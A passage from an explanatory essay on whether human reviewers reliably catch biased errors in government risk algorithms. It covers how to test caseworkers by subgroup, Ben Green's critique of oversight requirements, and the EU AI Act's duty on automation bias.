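To cover bias, the test would need to include mistakes about different subgroups. An agency could give each of 50 caseworkers 12 files in which the AI is wrong, six about citizens and six about foreign nationals, mixed with files in which it is right. That would give 300 mistakes per group, roughly enough to detect the difference between catching 20% and catching 30%. The agency would need more than that, because one caseworker's decisions tend to resemble each other. It would also need to count how often caseworkers reject correct recommendations,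 since caseworkers who reject everything would catch every mistake.

Trials in real offices need to account for how cases with advice are divided among reviewers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates two judges who hear cases with and without an algorithm's advice. The measured effect on decisions was larger when one judge heard all the cases with advice than when the judges split them equally, even though the same cases had advice both times. The simulation assumes that judges respond differently depending on how often they see advice, which may not be true of real judges. If it is, a trial like Dane County's, in which judges saw the score in half of their cases, could give a wrong estimate of the effect of showing it in every case.

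### Should the law rely on reviewers?

Ben Green, who ran the crime-prediction experiment with Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that lawmakers rely on human oversight before checking that it works. Many policies let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees the decision. These policies assume that people can do this reliably, but much of the evidence suggests they can't. Green thinks the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and reduce the pressure to fix or abandon them.

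Britain's benefits department may be an example. It cited the caseworker's final decision as a safeguard for its fraud model but did not have to show how often caseworkers corrected the model.

Green also argues that when a biased decision does harm, these rules let the agency and the company that sold the algorithm blame the caseworker who approved it. Gaube and colleagues also warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Green would require agencies to show that the proposed review works before they adopt the algorithm.

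One reply is that review has purposes besides catching bias. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain what happened to a person with the power to reverse the decision, and may reasonably feel disrespected if denied that chance. A reviewer can also deal with unusual facts that no model accounts for. These are good reasons to keep appeals and to let staff depart from a recommendation, but weaker reasons to trust review as protection against bias. This is because people appeal only if they know something has gone wrong, and a subgroup's extra errors may look like ordinary decisions.

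Another reply is that review sometimes reduces bias. Walter points to the Allegheny County staff who rejected many wrong scores. Grimon and Mills found that child welfare staff who used a risk score had smaller gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, gender and income than the algorithm would have had on its own. These results are compatible with Green's position, since an agency could use such evidence to justify its review. Both Green and Walter would rely on reviewers only with evidence that review works, although Walter describes Green as wanting to abandon oversight altogether.

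They still need to decide what to do when review fails the test. Walter argues in a policy brief that the law should then limit or prohibit human oversight. In The Parliament Magazine, he says instead that a biased system should not go into use in its current form if people can't prevent the bias. The second answer is safer when the model itself is biased. If the model is fair and the reviewers introduce the bias, removing their discretion may be better, provided that the people affected can still appeal.

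The AI Act's duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias is a poor substitute for such tests. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty names only the provider, who controls the software and its instructions. The employer controls workload, training and staffing, which can also cause automation bias. They think employers plausibly share the duty, but the Act doesn't say so. A provider might also treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning, or design software that encourages people to reject even good advice.

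Breaking the duty could lead to a substantial fine, but awareness is a state of mind and hard to prove. Repeating a whole review as an experiment would probably cost too much, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert testimony. They argue that the law should require measures that actually reduce automation bias, and that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on it.

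A duty to test reviewers would be easier to enforce, because an authority could ask for the results. It could check, for each subgroup, how many of the AI's mistakes reviewers corrected and how many of its correct recommendations they wrongly overrode. Regulators would still have to decide how large a difference between groups to allow, which the Act leaves open. The main high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so the bodies writing the standards have time to include such a test.
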